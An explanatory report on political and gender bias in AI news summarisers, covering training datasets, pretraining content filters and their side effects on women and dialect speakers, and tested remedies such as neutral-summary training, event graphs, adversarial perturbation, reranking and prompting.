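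A base model may look centrist only because its answers are inconsistent. In the election-survey comparison, the base models gave a nearly even mix of conservative and liberal answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* warns that base models often write incoherently or ignore instructions, which could hide an existing political lean. It adds that labellers may unintentionally introduce bias through their own cultural norms or by guessing what their employer wants.

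Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described disputes between two countries to models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Most base models could answer this question. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of seven model families, further training moved the answers in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region. With so few families, that count could be due to chance.

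The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after all the later training, which can include example answers and feedback from other AI models as well as human choices. They also accept that base models may have biases that their test didn't reveal.

Feng and colleagues showed that pretraining text can change a model's politics but didn't rule out other causes, so these results don't contradict theirs. Choosing between two countries or answering a survey is also very different from summarising an article.

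### Old news datasets in today's chat models

CNN/DailyMail and XSum directly shaped the summarisers of 2020. Their influence on current chat models is probably much weaker, though it is harder to trace because most developers do not publish their training data.

One likely route for the bias is through instruction collections such as FLAN, which recasts older research datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom and Multi-News, as instructions with answers. Developers have used FLAN for fine-tuning, and a version of the pretraining corpus Dolma includes it. Yahia and colleagues found that removing FLAN from the training data lowered the overall stereotype score on one benchmark but raised the score for physical appearance. FLAN also covers many tasks unrelated to news, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the news summaries.

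The articles may also be in the web pages used for pretraining, but only as a tiny part of them. If the average CNN/DailyMail article has 700 words, the whole dataset has about 220 million words, which would be roughly 0.01% of Dolma's approximately three trillion tokens. The habits of journalists in general probably matter far more, because a web collection contains news from thousands of other sites.

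Chat models can also learn to summarise news without the old reference summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, at equal length, people rated the Reddit-trained model's news summaries above the CNN/DailyMail highlights. For the chat models that followed, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows a labelling screen on which people rank summaries of a news article. Labellers had therefore taken over part of the role of CNN's editors. AI models now supply some of these judgements too, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

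The errors of Llama-2, an early chat model, also suggest that the old datasets had less influence, since most of the people it hallucinated were politicians, not CNN or BBC contributors. Researchers could test this properly by fine-tuning two copies of an open model such as OLMo, one with the old news summaries and one without, and comparing which people each copy omits or hallucinates.

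## Why does removing offensive content leave these biases in place?

Offensive-content filters remove sexual, abusive or hateful text. Gender skew and political slant mostly come from inoffensive text, such as football reports, election coverage or an account of a port strike that quotes only the employers. The filters leave these articles in the dataset, so the imbalance remains. Some filters make the gender skew slightly worse because they remove a larger share of the text about women than of the text about men.

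### How the filters work

Developers usually filter web text for pretraining in several steps. The step that needs the least computation looks only at web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address that gives more serious words more weight.

A word list filters web pages by the words they contain. The creators of C4, the web collection used to pretrain Google's T5, deleted every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so this filter could delete health advice for teenagers along with pornography.

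A toxicity classifier learns from examples labelled by people. Jigsaw's Perspective, which is widely used, learned from online comments that annotators had marked for obscenity, insults, threats or attacks on identity groups. It scores each text from 0 to 1 to estimate the probability that the text is toxic. A text that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily more abusive. The developer picks a threshold and deletes every text that scores above it.

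Quality filters have a different purpose. They keep pages that resemble a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia or published books, and discard the rest.

OpenAI used simpler rules for its Reddit summarisation data. It removed posts with explicit sexual content or mentions of suicide, and it removed reference summaries with too much profanity from the pairs used for fine-tuning. Most of the remaining posts were about relationships. A post in which a man calls his girlfriend irrational for wanting to keep her job would pass all these rules if he avoided swearing.

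*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data, including the ones above. The reports on ten models or model families, among them GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned none of them. Recent reports tended to describe filters more vaguely than reports from a few years earlier did. Few developers had tried to prevent filters from making under-represented groups even scarcer in the data.

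### Why an inoffensive imbalance gets through

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that the term "toxicity" usually leaves out "subtle or distributional biases", and that some biases can be seen only across many samples.

In Steen and Markert's count, for example, 86% of the gendered words in XSum's sport articles were male. Each article is harmless on its own, and the skew comes from having thousands of them. A filter that assesses one document at a time would miss this even if it judged every document correctly, because it doesn't compare documents.

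Filters also miss slanted wording and selection, for similar reasons. In the report on the port strike, the verb "threatened" may be unfair, but it isn't abusive, so a filter would leave it in. A filter also can't add a pay cut that the reporter never mentioned, because it only removes text.

C4 illustrates how easily news passes a word-list filter. Dodge and colleagues found 15% of the reference summaries in XSum's test set word for word in C4, so the pages containing those BBC sentences had passed the filter. The other 85% may have been missing from the web crawl rather than filtered out.

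Dodge and colleagues also found a biased association in the filtered text when they counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". The share of positive words was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. In New York Times articles the gap was 4.5 points, and in Al Jazeera articles there was none. The association therefore depended partly on which outlets were in the collection, and filtering with a list of obscene words does not change that. A question-answering model built on T5 had a similar bias, although Dodge and colleagues did not show that C4 caused it.

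In Rickman's study of care notes, T5 also described some women and men differently, even though its pretraining data had been filtered. But without an unfiltered T5 for comparison, we can't tell whether the filter made such differences more or less common.

### How little the male share can move

Suppose a collection has 100,000 articles with ten gendered words each, and 700,000 of those million words (70%) are male. A filter then removes 5% of the articles, which contain 50,000 gendered words. The effect on the male share depends on how many of the removed words are male.

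| Male share of the removed words | Male words left | Female words left | Male share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 662,500 | 287,500 | 69.7% |
| 40% | 680,000 | 270,000 | 71.6% |
| 100% | 650,000 | 300,000 | 68.4% |

In the first row, the removed articles have a slightly higher share of male words than the collection, and the collection's male share barely changes. In the second, the removed articles mention women more often than men, as pornography and celebrity gossip might, so the male share rises. The third row shows the largest reduction that removing 5% could achieve. Even if every gendered word removed were male, the collection would still be 68% male. To reach an even split by removing only male words, the developer would have to delete 400,000 of them, or 40% of all the gendered words.

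Stranisci and Hardmeier give real figures for this kind of calculation. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each from a 2024 crawl and used software to find mentions of people listed in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. The average sample had about 128,000 mentions, 78.5% of which were of men. They then applied seven filters and reported results separately for people of Western origin and people with origins in formerly colonised countries. The table combines the two groups.

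| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Male share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 78.8% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 78.6% |
| Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 78.5% |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| Classifier used for The Pile | 0.2% | 0.8% | 78.6% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 77.9% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 75.3% |

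The first five filters target offensive text. Four of them removed mentions of women at a clearly higher rate than mentions of men, but none changed the male share by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The two quality filters had a larger effect and lowered the male share. The stricter one lowered it by about three points, but only by discarding 42% of all mentions. It was also poor at removing offensive text, keeping 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

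Part of the effect on women comes from pornography. Among Western women, the occupation that the offensive-content filters removed most often was pornographic actor, although it was not among their most common occupations in the samples. Many developers would accept a slightly more male collection to remove that material. Other matches are harder to defend, such as the phrase "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for HateBase and is common in harmless articles about families.

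These figures have two limitations. Wikidata covers more men than women, so the 78.5% partly reflects who has an entry. This test used the word lists to remove single sentences, whereas C4's creators deleted whole pages, so the list probably had a larger effect on C4.

### What C4's word list removed

The word list removed about 30 million of C4's 395 million pages, or 8%. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, so they contained 21% of the text. A long page has more chances to include a listed word, so the list is especially likely to delete long articles.

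Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the removed pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage, including debates over legislation, so the list had removed some ordinary political argument without being designed to.

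The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that a language model classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. The model had learned the dialects from tweets, so it may have misclassified many longer web pages, but the gap is so wide that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text.

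### What happens to models trained on filtered text

Filtering does make models less abusive. Welbl and colleagues trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 after removing pages whose Perspective toxicity scores exceeded various thresholds. They had each version write 25 short texts at a time and checked whether any scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text fell from 16% for the original model to 4% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. With toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 41%. Human raters also judged the filtered models' texts less toxic.

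The strictest filter left 22% of the pages, and the model trained on them was worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about the same as that of a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered pages.

The filter also introduced a gender bias. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, its loss rose for both, but more for actresses. Welbl and colleagues did not test summaries, so we can't tell whether this gap would make a summariser leave women out or describe them less accurately.

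Toxicity classifiers can cause such gaps by learning to treat a dialect or the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain that this can happen because annotators of the training data sometimes mistake African American English for abuse, and because a lot of real abuse is aimed at minorities. In Welbl and colleagues' tests, the most heavily filtered model produced some texts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 30% of these contained the word "gay".

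Xu and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by fine-tuning it on non-toxic text, steering its output away from toxic wording, or generating several texts and keeping the least toxic one. They did not filter its pretraining data. One steering method roughly doubled the model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Human raters also found that the models' continuations of tweets went off topic more often when the tweet was in African American English. A summariser with this problem would serve some writers worse than others, though Xu and colleagues did not test summarisation.

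Filtering had some benefit for dialect speakers. With Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, human ratings of toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in White-aligned English. Speakers of both dialects would see less abuse, but the model also became worse at predicting African American English in particular.

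Filtered models are also worse at recognising abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, then fine-tuned them on the same tasks. The models with the strictest toxicity filters wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages, gave the best results at identifying toxic text.

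Toxicity filters also lowered question-answering scores. Filtering out 24% of C4 reduced the average score by about 2%, and filtering out 39% reduced it by 2.7%. Some of this loss could come from having less training text. But Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 and raised the average by 1.2%, so the kind of text removed matters as well as the amount.

A summariser may need to recognise abuse to report news accurately. If an article describes threats against a woman standing for parliament, a summariser that mistook them for ordinary criticism would misreport the story. A strict filter might remove such articles from the training data because they quote the threats, leaving fewer examples of women in politics and of how journalists write about abuse.

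### Do people agree with the filters?

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from the web. Guardrails are models that check prompts and answers while a chat model is in use. Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one.

The two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures exaggerate how often filters are wrong in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also a very small panel, though they agreed 85% of the time.

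Some of the students' reasons for keeping a sentence would be hard to build into a word list. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information. One filter had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, for example. The students also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, including an advertisement for webcam performers that one student thought objectified sex workers.

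In the audit, C4's word list also flagged 61% of the sentences about women and 47% of those about men, while Meta's Llama Guard flagged 30% and 19%. These percentages include only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they do not show that the filters flag women more often overall. Suppose the filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about women and 20 of 1,000 about men, and the word list flags 6 of those 10 and 9 of those 20. Its rate would be 60% for women and 45% for men, even though it flagged fewer sentences about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study gives better evidence about overall rates because it counted all mentions.

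### Where filtering works well

Filters are much better at removing a subject than at correcting an imbalance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related subjects such as biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which is hard to study in small models.

Their method removes individual tokens instead of whole pages. A small classifier first labels each token in the pretraining data as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, each medical token is also replaced with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

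At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the placeholder version on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse on biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

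Token filtering might also avoid some of the damage done by C4's word list, because a long article with one obscene quotation would lose only the quotation. Rathi and Radford did not test this or measure how token filtering affects mentions of women and men.

However, the method works because medical knowledge is concentrated in recognisable words and passages, whereas gender skew is spread across ordinary language. The words that connect men with sport are "he", "season", "club" and thousands of others that a model needs in order to write English. Removing every "he" from a match report would not turn it into a report about women. To weaken the association, a filter would have to delete reports of men's matches that are accurate and contribute to the bias only through their number.

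Rathi and Radford draw a similar distinction between medical and toxic text. After filtering, a model can identify medical text because it contains tokens the model has not learned. Toxic text is harder to identify because most of its words also occur in harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford call pretraining filters a "blunt instrument". They expect their results to extend to "fuzzy" characteristics of a model, but they have not tested this.

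### Could a filter remove political slant?

A developer could filter out political text by blocking the most partisan websites or training a classifier to delete slanted articles. It is less clear that the remaining text would be balanced.

Blocking whole outlets would be crude, since Braghieri and colleagues found that most of the variation in slant lies within outlets. Blocking a website would remove its neutral reporting along with its slanted articles, and would leave slanted articles from other outlets in place.

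Classifying each article is more precise in principle, but the classifiers make many mistakes. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Their medical classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, while Baly and colleagues' improved classifier, working from the text alone, gave the wrong political label to about half of the articles from unfamiliar outlets. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can partly make up for a weak classifier by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model. For politics, filtering more aggressively would mean deleting a lot of ordinary reporting.

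A filter that misses more partisan articles on one side than the other could even increase the slant. Ceron and colleagues' classifier detected 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. If a developer used it to remove partisan articles from a collection with 200 left-leaning articles and 100 right-leaning ones, it would, at those rates, delete 118 left-leaning articles and 75 right-leaning ones, leaving 82 and 25. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning articles would rise from 2:1 to more than 3:1.

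Even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have to decide which views to exclude. One sentence in the 2026 audit accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as future voters. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrails labelled it unsafe. One student objected that removing it would mean losing "some political points of view". Overall, the students wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed a political viewpoint and to remove 17 because they were politically slanted. Slant and viewpoint are hard to separate because a reader who shares an opinion may not notice its slant.

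Some guardrails already have a category for politics. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, 23% of those that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe were labelled "politically sensitive". But guardrails are not designed to select training data. A developer who used that category to do so would be deciding which political subjects a model could learn about, and would probably exclude critics of a government more than its supporters.

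A narrower filter could remove threats, incitement and dehumanising language from every side. Such a rule is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on which party benefits, but it would leave most political slant in place. Feng and colleagues found that partisan text could still shift a model's politics after they had removed hateful material.

Removing strong opinions from the training data could also make a model worse at summarising them. Models that had seen fewer examples of toxic text were worse at recognising it, and the same might be true of partisan arguments. A summariser that had rarely seen arguments for closing the border or abolishing the police might misstate or soften them. None of these studies tested this, but it would be a serious fault in a tool people use to find out what someone else thinks.

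## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Several methods reduce measured political slant in summaries, but most of them also lose some accuracy or content. Only some researchers have checked the reduction with a measure they did not use to build the method. Remedies for gender bias in summaries remain largely untested.

### Changing the training data

A developer can correct the gender skew in a dataset by adding a gender-swapped copy of every article and its reference summary, with the names, pronouns and titles changed in both. In XSum, 74% of the articles' gendered words are male. In the copies, 26% would be, so the enlarged dataset would be evenly split. Every match report would appear once with men and once with women, which should weaken the link between men and sport.

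Adding gender-swapped copies of the training text would double the amount to train on, and some of the copies would be false. For example, a story about a company's first female chief executive would become one about its first male chief executive. Because the copies would be added after pretraining, they might also do little to stop models from inserting the names of politicians learned in pretraining.

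No published study seems to have tested this method on a news summariser. A name-swap test alone would not be enough, because a model trained on swapped names would probably pass it. Researchers should also check something the training didn't target, such as whether summaries describe women's and men's illnesses in equal detail, as Rickman did with care notes.

A developer can try to reduce political bias by balancing the sources. Huang and colleagues compared summaries from their full collection with summaries of only those events that had equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. Summaries of the balanced events kept a larger share of the names, and for most models their political mix was closer to that of the articles. However, the gap between the best- and worst-represented sides was usually wider, and sentiment towards people changed more. Most of the balanced events probably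 had only three articles, and so fewer names to keep, which could explain the larger share. The test balanced only the articles that finished models summarised, and balancing the training data might have a different effect.

A developer could also remove pairs in which the reference summary and the article have different slants. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P^3SUM*, used a classifier to label both texts as left, centre or right. The labels differed for 57% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs and 61% of the XSum pairs. This is the closest thing to an audit of slant in the reference summaries, but the classifier labelled the article left and its summary right in 38% of the XSum pairs. BBC journalists are unlikely to have written right-leaning introductions to left-leaning articles that often. The classifier was trained on American news, and XSum's summaries average only 23 words, so it probably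 misreads many of them. A filter based on it would discard most of the dataset for doubtful reasons.

Slanted reference summaries may still bias a model's summaries. Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT an article with its reference summary, then asked it to summarise the same article. When the reference was further right or left than the article, ChatGPT's summary was more likely to shift in the same direction. ChatGPT may just have been copying the example, but fine-tuning on slanted references could have a similar effect.

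Better documentation would take much less work than any of these changes. It can help the next developer choose a dataset or decide what to test, though it can't change a finished model.

### Training on neutral summaries

In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) trained BART to write one neutral summary of three reports on the same event, one each from the left, centre and right. They collected 3,564 such sets of reports from AllSides, whose editors write neutral summaries by hand. Because headlines often reveal an article's slant, their main model writes a neutral headline before the summary.

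The arousal score measures loaded language using a dictionary that rates how positive and how intense words are. It ignores any word that also appears in the editors' summary, keeps the remaining words that are clearly positive or negative, and adds up their intensity ratings. Suppose a model writes that "furious" dockers began a "crippling" strike, and the editors' summary contains "strike" but neither adjective. If the dictionary rates the adjectives 0.9 and 0.7 for intensity, the score is 1.6.

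The source articles scored 10.40, summaries from ordinary fine-tuning 2.85, and those from the headline-first model 2.53. Much of the drop from articles to summaries could be due to length, because the score is a total and longer texts contain more words to count. Length may also help explain why BART scored 3.32 after training on CNN/DailyMail but 8.61 after training on Multi-News, whose reference summaries are nearly five times as long. Lee and colleagues suspect that invented content is the cause, and give an example in which a model made up an angry tweet by Trump about the media.

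The headline-first model made a small gain over ordinary fine-tuning, but its faithfulness score, which checks whether the summary and the articles give the same answers to questions, fell sharply from 58.50 to 45.95. In one example, the model with ordinary fine-tuning copied a sentence from the right-wing report that called an investigation into Trump "a waste of time and taxpayer money". The headline-first model avoided the insult but named the wrong congressional committee.

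When people judged which summary in each of 50 pairs was more biased, their judgments matched the arousal score 80% of the time. But the score can't detect one-sided content in calm language, so a summary that gave only the employers' case in the port strike could score zero.

### Mapping the events

Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to deal with one-sided content as well as loaded words. Their software maps the events in the three articles, showing which events came before or caused others, and labels any moral judgement of them. It also links mentions of the same event in different articles. If all three newspapers report the closed docks but only one reports the pay cut, the map shows the difference. The summariser receives the map both as tables in its prompt and as a list of numbers that the researchers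 tune during training.

With the map, a fine-tuned Llama-2 model's arousal score fell from 2.81 to 2.46, while its ROUGE-1 score (single-word overlap with the editors' summaries) rose from 42.3 to 45.1. Its polarisation score, the probability that a classifier assigns to left or right rather than centre, fell from 30.3% to 27.9%. Two graduate students also rated summaries (higher is better) without knowing which model had written them.

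| Ratings out of 100 | Neutral wording | Balanced content | Nothing invented | Important content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS | 86 | 88 | 72 | 68 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 81 | 79 | 90 | 97 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 83 | 85 | 68 | 74 |
| Llama-2 with event map | 91 | 90 | 84 | 87 |

The map therefore improved neutrality without an apparent loss of content, and human raters also saw the gain. The sample was small, though. Llama-2's content percentages fit samples of 38 or 39 summaries, which would mean the map improved only five or six of them on each content question. GPT-4 kept more of the important content and invented less than either version of Llama-2, but its summaries seemed more slanted to the raters.

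The map contains many mistakes. Its moral labels scored only 41 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels, and its labels for the order of events scored 47. The links between articles seem to matter most, since using them alone produced nearly 90% of the reduction in polarisation.

Lei and Huang also tested a cheaper version with GPT-3.5, showing it a worked example and asking it to describe the events before summarising. Polarisation fell from 77% to 32%, but the worked example alone reduced it to 44%, about three quarters of the improvement. The editors' summaries and the classifier's training labels both came from AllSides, so the classifier may partly be detecting AllSides' house style.

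### Disturbing the word representations

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to make summarisers less sensitive to small clues such as a person's name. Their method works on models with an encoder, which converts the article into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the summary. During fine-tuning, the program first measures the loss L, the model's error in predicting the reference summary. It then changes the encoder's numbers, e, in the direction that increases the error:

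e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e)

The sign is +1 or −1, so each number moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. With ε at 0.01, a value of 0.35 becomes 0.36 if raising it would increase the error, and 0.34 if lowering it would. The model then learns to produce the same reference summary from the altered numbers. If a slight change to a name's representation no longer changes the output much, the name should have less influence on the facts the model adds.

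Gupta and colleagues tested this on the Wikipedia biographies that Ladhak and colleagues used to measure false nationalities, and on left, centre and right reports from AllSides. They compared it with back-translation, which translates the training articles into German and back, then adds the resulting paraphrases to the training data.

| | False nationalities | ROUGE-1 on XSum | Arousal score | ROUGE-1 on AllSides reports |
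|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.61% | 43.5 | 2.09 | 45.9 |
| BART, back-translation | 3.96% | 41.9 | 2.17 | 46.5 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.0 | 0.92 | 43.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.76% | 40.0 | 3.26 | 44.8 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 37.9 | 0.84 | 41.1 |

AdvSumm removed more than two thirds of BART's false nationalities. With Asian names, the rate fell from 13.4% to 4.4%. Flan-T5 already made few such errors, so it gained almost no benefit, and it lost two ROUGE points. Lighter fine-tuning may be a simpler option. It roughly halved BART's errors in Ladhak and colleagues' study, but the two studies started from different error rates, so their results can't be compared directly.

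The nationality result is more convincing than the political one. Gupta and colleagues chose the strength of the disturbance from Flan-T5's arousal and ROUGE scores on political news, then used the same setting for nationality. The political result is less independent of that choice, because Flan-T5's scores in the tuning table are identical to its final results, although the paper describes tuning on one set of articles and testing on another.

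The tuning table also shows a weakness in the arousal score. With a disturbance ten times as strong, the score improved from 0.84 to 0.45 (lower is more neutral), but ROUGE-1 fell from 41.1 to 14.5. A nearly useless summary can therefore score as very neutral. Even at the chosen strength, one summary of a Texas church shooting added three wounded people who were not in the article.

Gupta and colleagues did not test gender bias, so nobody knows whether AdvSumm would make the people a model invents in its summaries less likely to be men. They also haven't adapted it to models without a separate encoder, which include most chat models.

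### Choosing from several summaries

In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tried to summarise one side's opinions accurately instead of producing a neutral summary. With a summary of each side, a reader could compare the union's case in the port strike with the employers'. They had Llama 3.1 8B write nine summaries of each set of political passages, used Qwen 2.5 14B to score them for coverage of that side's main points and faithfulness to its passages, and kept the best. They also trained a version of Llama to write summaries more like its own high-scoring ones than its low-scoring ones.

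People then compared the points in the summaries with those in the passages.

| Points per summary | Included | Missed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary summary | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Best of nine | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| After training on the rankings | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

AlignScore, a faithfulness measure not used in the selection, also improved, as did a coverage score from a different model. This is better evidence than most remedies have. The summaries also did not rely more on copying, but even the trained version missed more points than it included. The scores combine left and right, so they don't show whether both sides benefited equally.

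Writing nine summaries takes far more computing than writing one. The extra training shifts much of that computing to a single stage before the model is used. Asking several copies of the model to debate, or one copy to revise its own work, improved the results only slightly.

Huang and colleagues had less success with a judge model. The largest model in each family compared summaries by all the models in that family, two at a time, and chose the fairest by majority vote. For Gemma, the chosen summaries matched the articles' political mix better but did worse on most other measures. For Llama, the gap between the political sides narrowed and the other scores stayed about the same. Qwen's scores hardly changed.

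The judges' instructions listed almost the same qualities that Huang and colleagues later measured, so the test favoured the method. Fairness may be harder to judge than coverage. A model can check whether a summary includes a particular argument, but these judges had to weigh giving each side equal space against staying faithful to a set of articles that represented the sides unequally.

### Asking the model to be fair

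Changing the prompt is the cheapest remedy. Huang and colleagues tried four versions on a medium-sized model from each family:

- The instruction prompt asked the model to separate facts from opinions and represent different perspectives evenly.
- The persona prompt told the model that it was an unbiased assistant.
- The structured prompt listed steps, such as identifying each side's view and acknowledging when an article was one-sided.
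- The reference prompt gave each publisher's name and political leaning, and asked the model to preserve each article's emphasis and its attitude towards people.

The effects on tone and political balance depended on the model. The structured prompt was the most consistent, while the reference prompt produced the largest gains in neutral tone. But all three models, which named only 8% to 10% of the people and organisations in the articles with the ordinary prompt, named an even smaller share with these prompts. A prompt intended to include more viewpoints could leave out more of the people who held them.

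No prompt made much difference to sentiment towards named people and organisations. Huang and colleagues suspect that prompts affect the surface of the text more than the model's internal associations. Their measure covers only two names per event, so it could also miss a modest improvement.

The loss in summary quality is uncertain. Huang and colleagues had no human-written summaries, so they measured ROUGE against the articles. The reference prompt appeared to reduce quality the most, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's ROUGE-1 score from 0.375 to 0.337. However, the published scores fall by exactly 0.038 for at least six Llama and Qwen models, in all four article orders. These models choose words partly at random, so 24 separate runs should not produce identical drops. Until someone explains the pattern, the figures are not a reliable measure of the loss.

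Instructions to preserve an article's political stance were unreliable in Liu and colleagues' tests. On XSum, they raised the share of Llama-2's summaries with the same political label as the article from 43% to 52%, but lowered Vicuna's from 53% to 46%.

### Neutral wording or the author's view?

Liu and colleagues argue that a summariser should keep the author's perspective rather than make it neutral. Their system, P3Sum, turns random noise into a whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, a classifier labels the draft left, centre or right. If the label differs from the article's, P3Sum shifts the draft towards the article's label.

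On CNN/DailyMail, 55% of P3Sum's summaries had the same label as the article, compared with 40% without steering and 49% for BRIO, the best competing system. On XSum, steering raised the figure by only two percentage points. P3Sum is slow, and its ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail was lower than BRIO's (41.1 compared with 46.2).

Liu and colleagues used the same classifier to steer the summaries and to score them, so the gain may not hold on another measure. Some of the classifier's labels are also puzzling. For example, it labelled a BRIO summary right-leaning for reporting that Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change. A better test would be to ask readers to describe the author's opinion from the summary alone, and then compare their answers with the article.

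NeuS (Lee and colleagues) aims for neutral summaries, which conflicts with P3Sum's aim of preserving the author's stance (Liu and colleagues). If a columnist calls a port strike blackmail, a neutral summary would avoid the word, while a stance-preserving one would try to keep the columnist's hostility. In Xia and colleagues' browser tests, roughly three in ten slanted articles became more neutral, which is an improvement by NeuS's standard but a failure by P3Sum's.

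Clear attribution avoids much of this conflict, because a summary can report the accusation as the columnist's without adopting it. For a single opinion piece, this is better than removing the opinion, since the reader wants to know what the columnist thinks. Neutral wording is easier to defend when a summary combines reports from several outlets, because there is no single author to represent.

Neutral wording does not have to make a summary less accurate. Edge, which toned down slanted articles the most, was also the most accurate of the three browsers. The articles fully supported 88% of the sentences in its summaries, compared with 83% for Comet and 77% for Chrome. But this measure checks only what a summary includes, so a summary could get a perfect score even if it left out the author's main argument.

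### What developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in chat models in late 2025. Both tests mainly measure how a model responds to questions and requests worded from different political positions on contested subjects. Neither appears to compare summaries of partisan news with the original articles. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still weaken one side's arguments when it summarises them.

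Edge's uneven treatment of left and right shows that developers need to test the finished product separately. They could collect articles that praise or attack each party with similar force, summarise them with the same instructions the product will use for customers' requests, and check whether the summaries keep each side's main arguments equally often.
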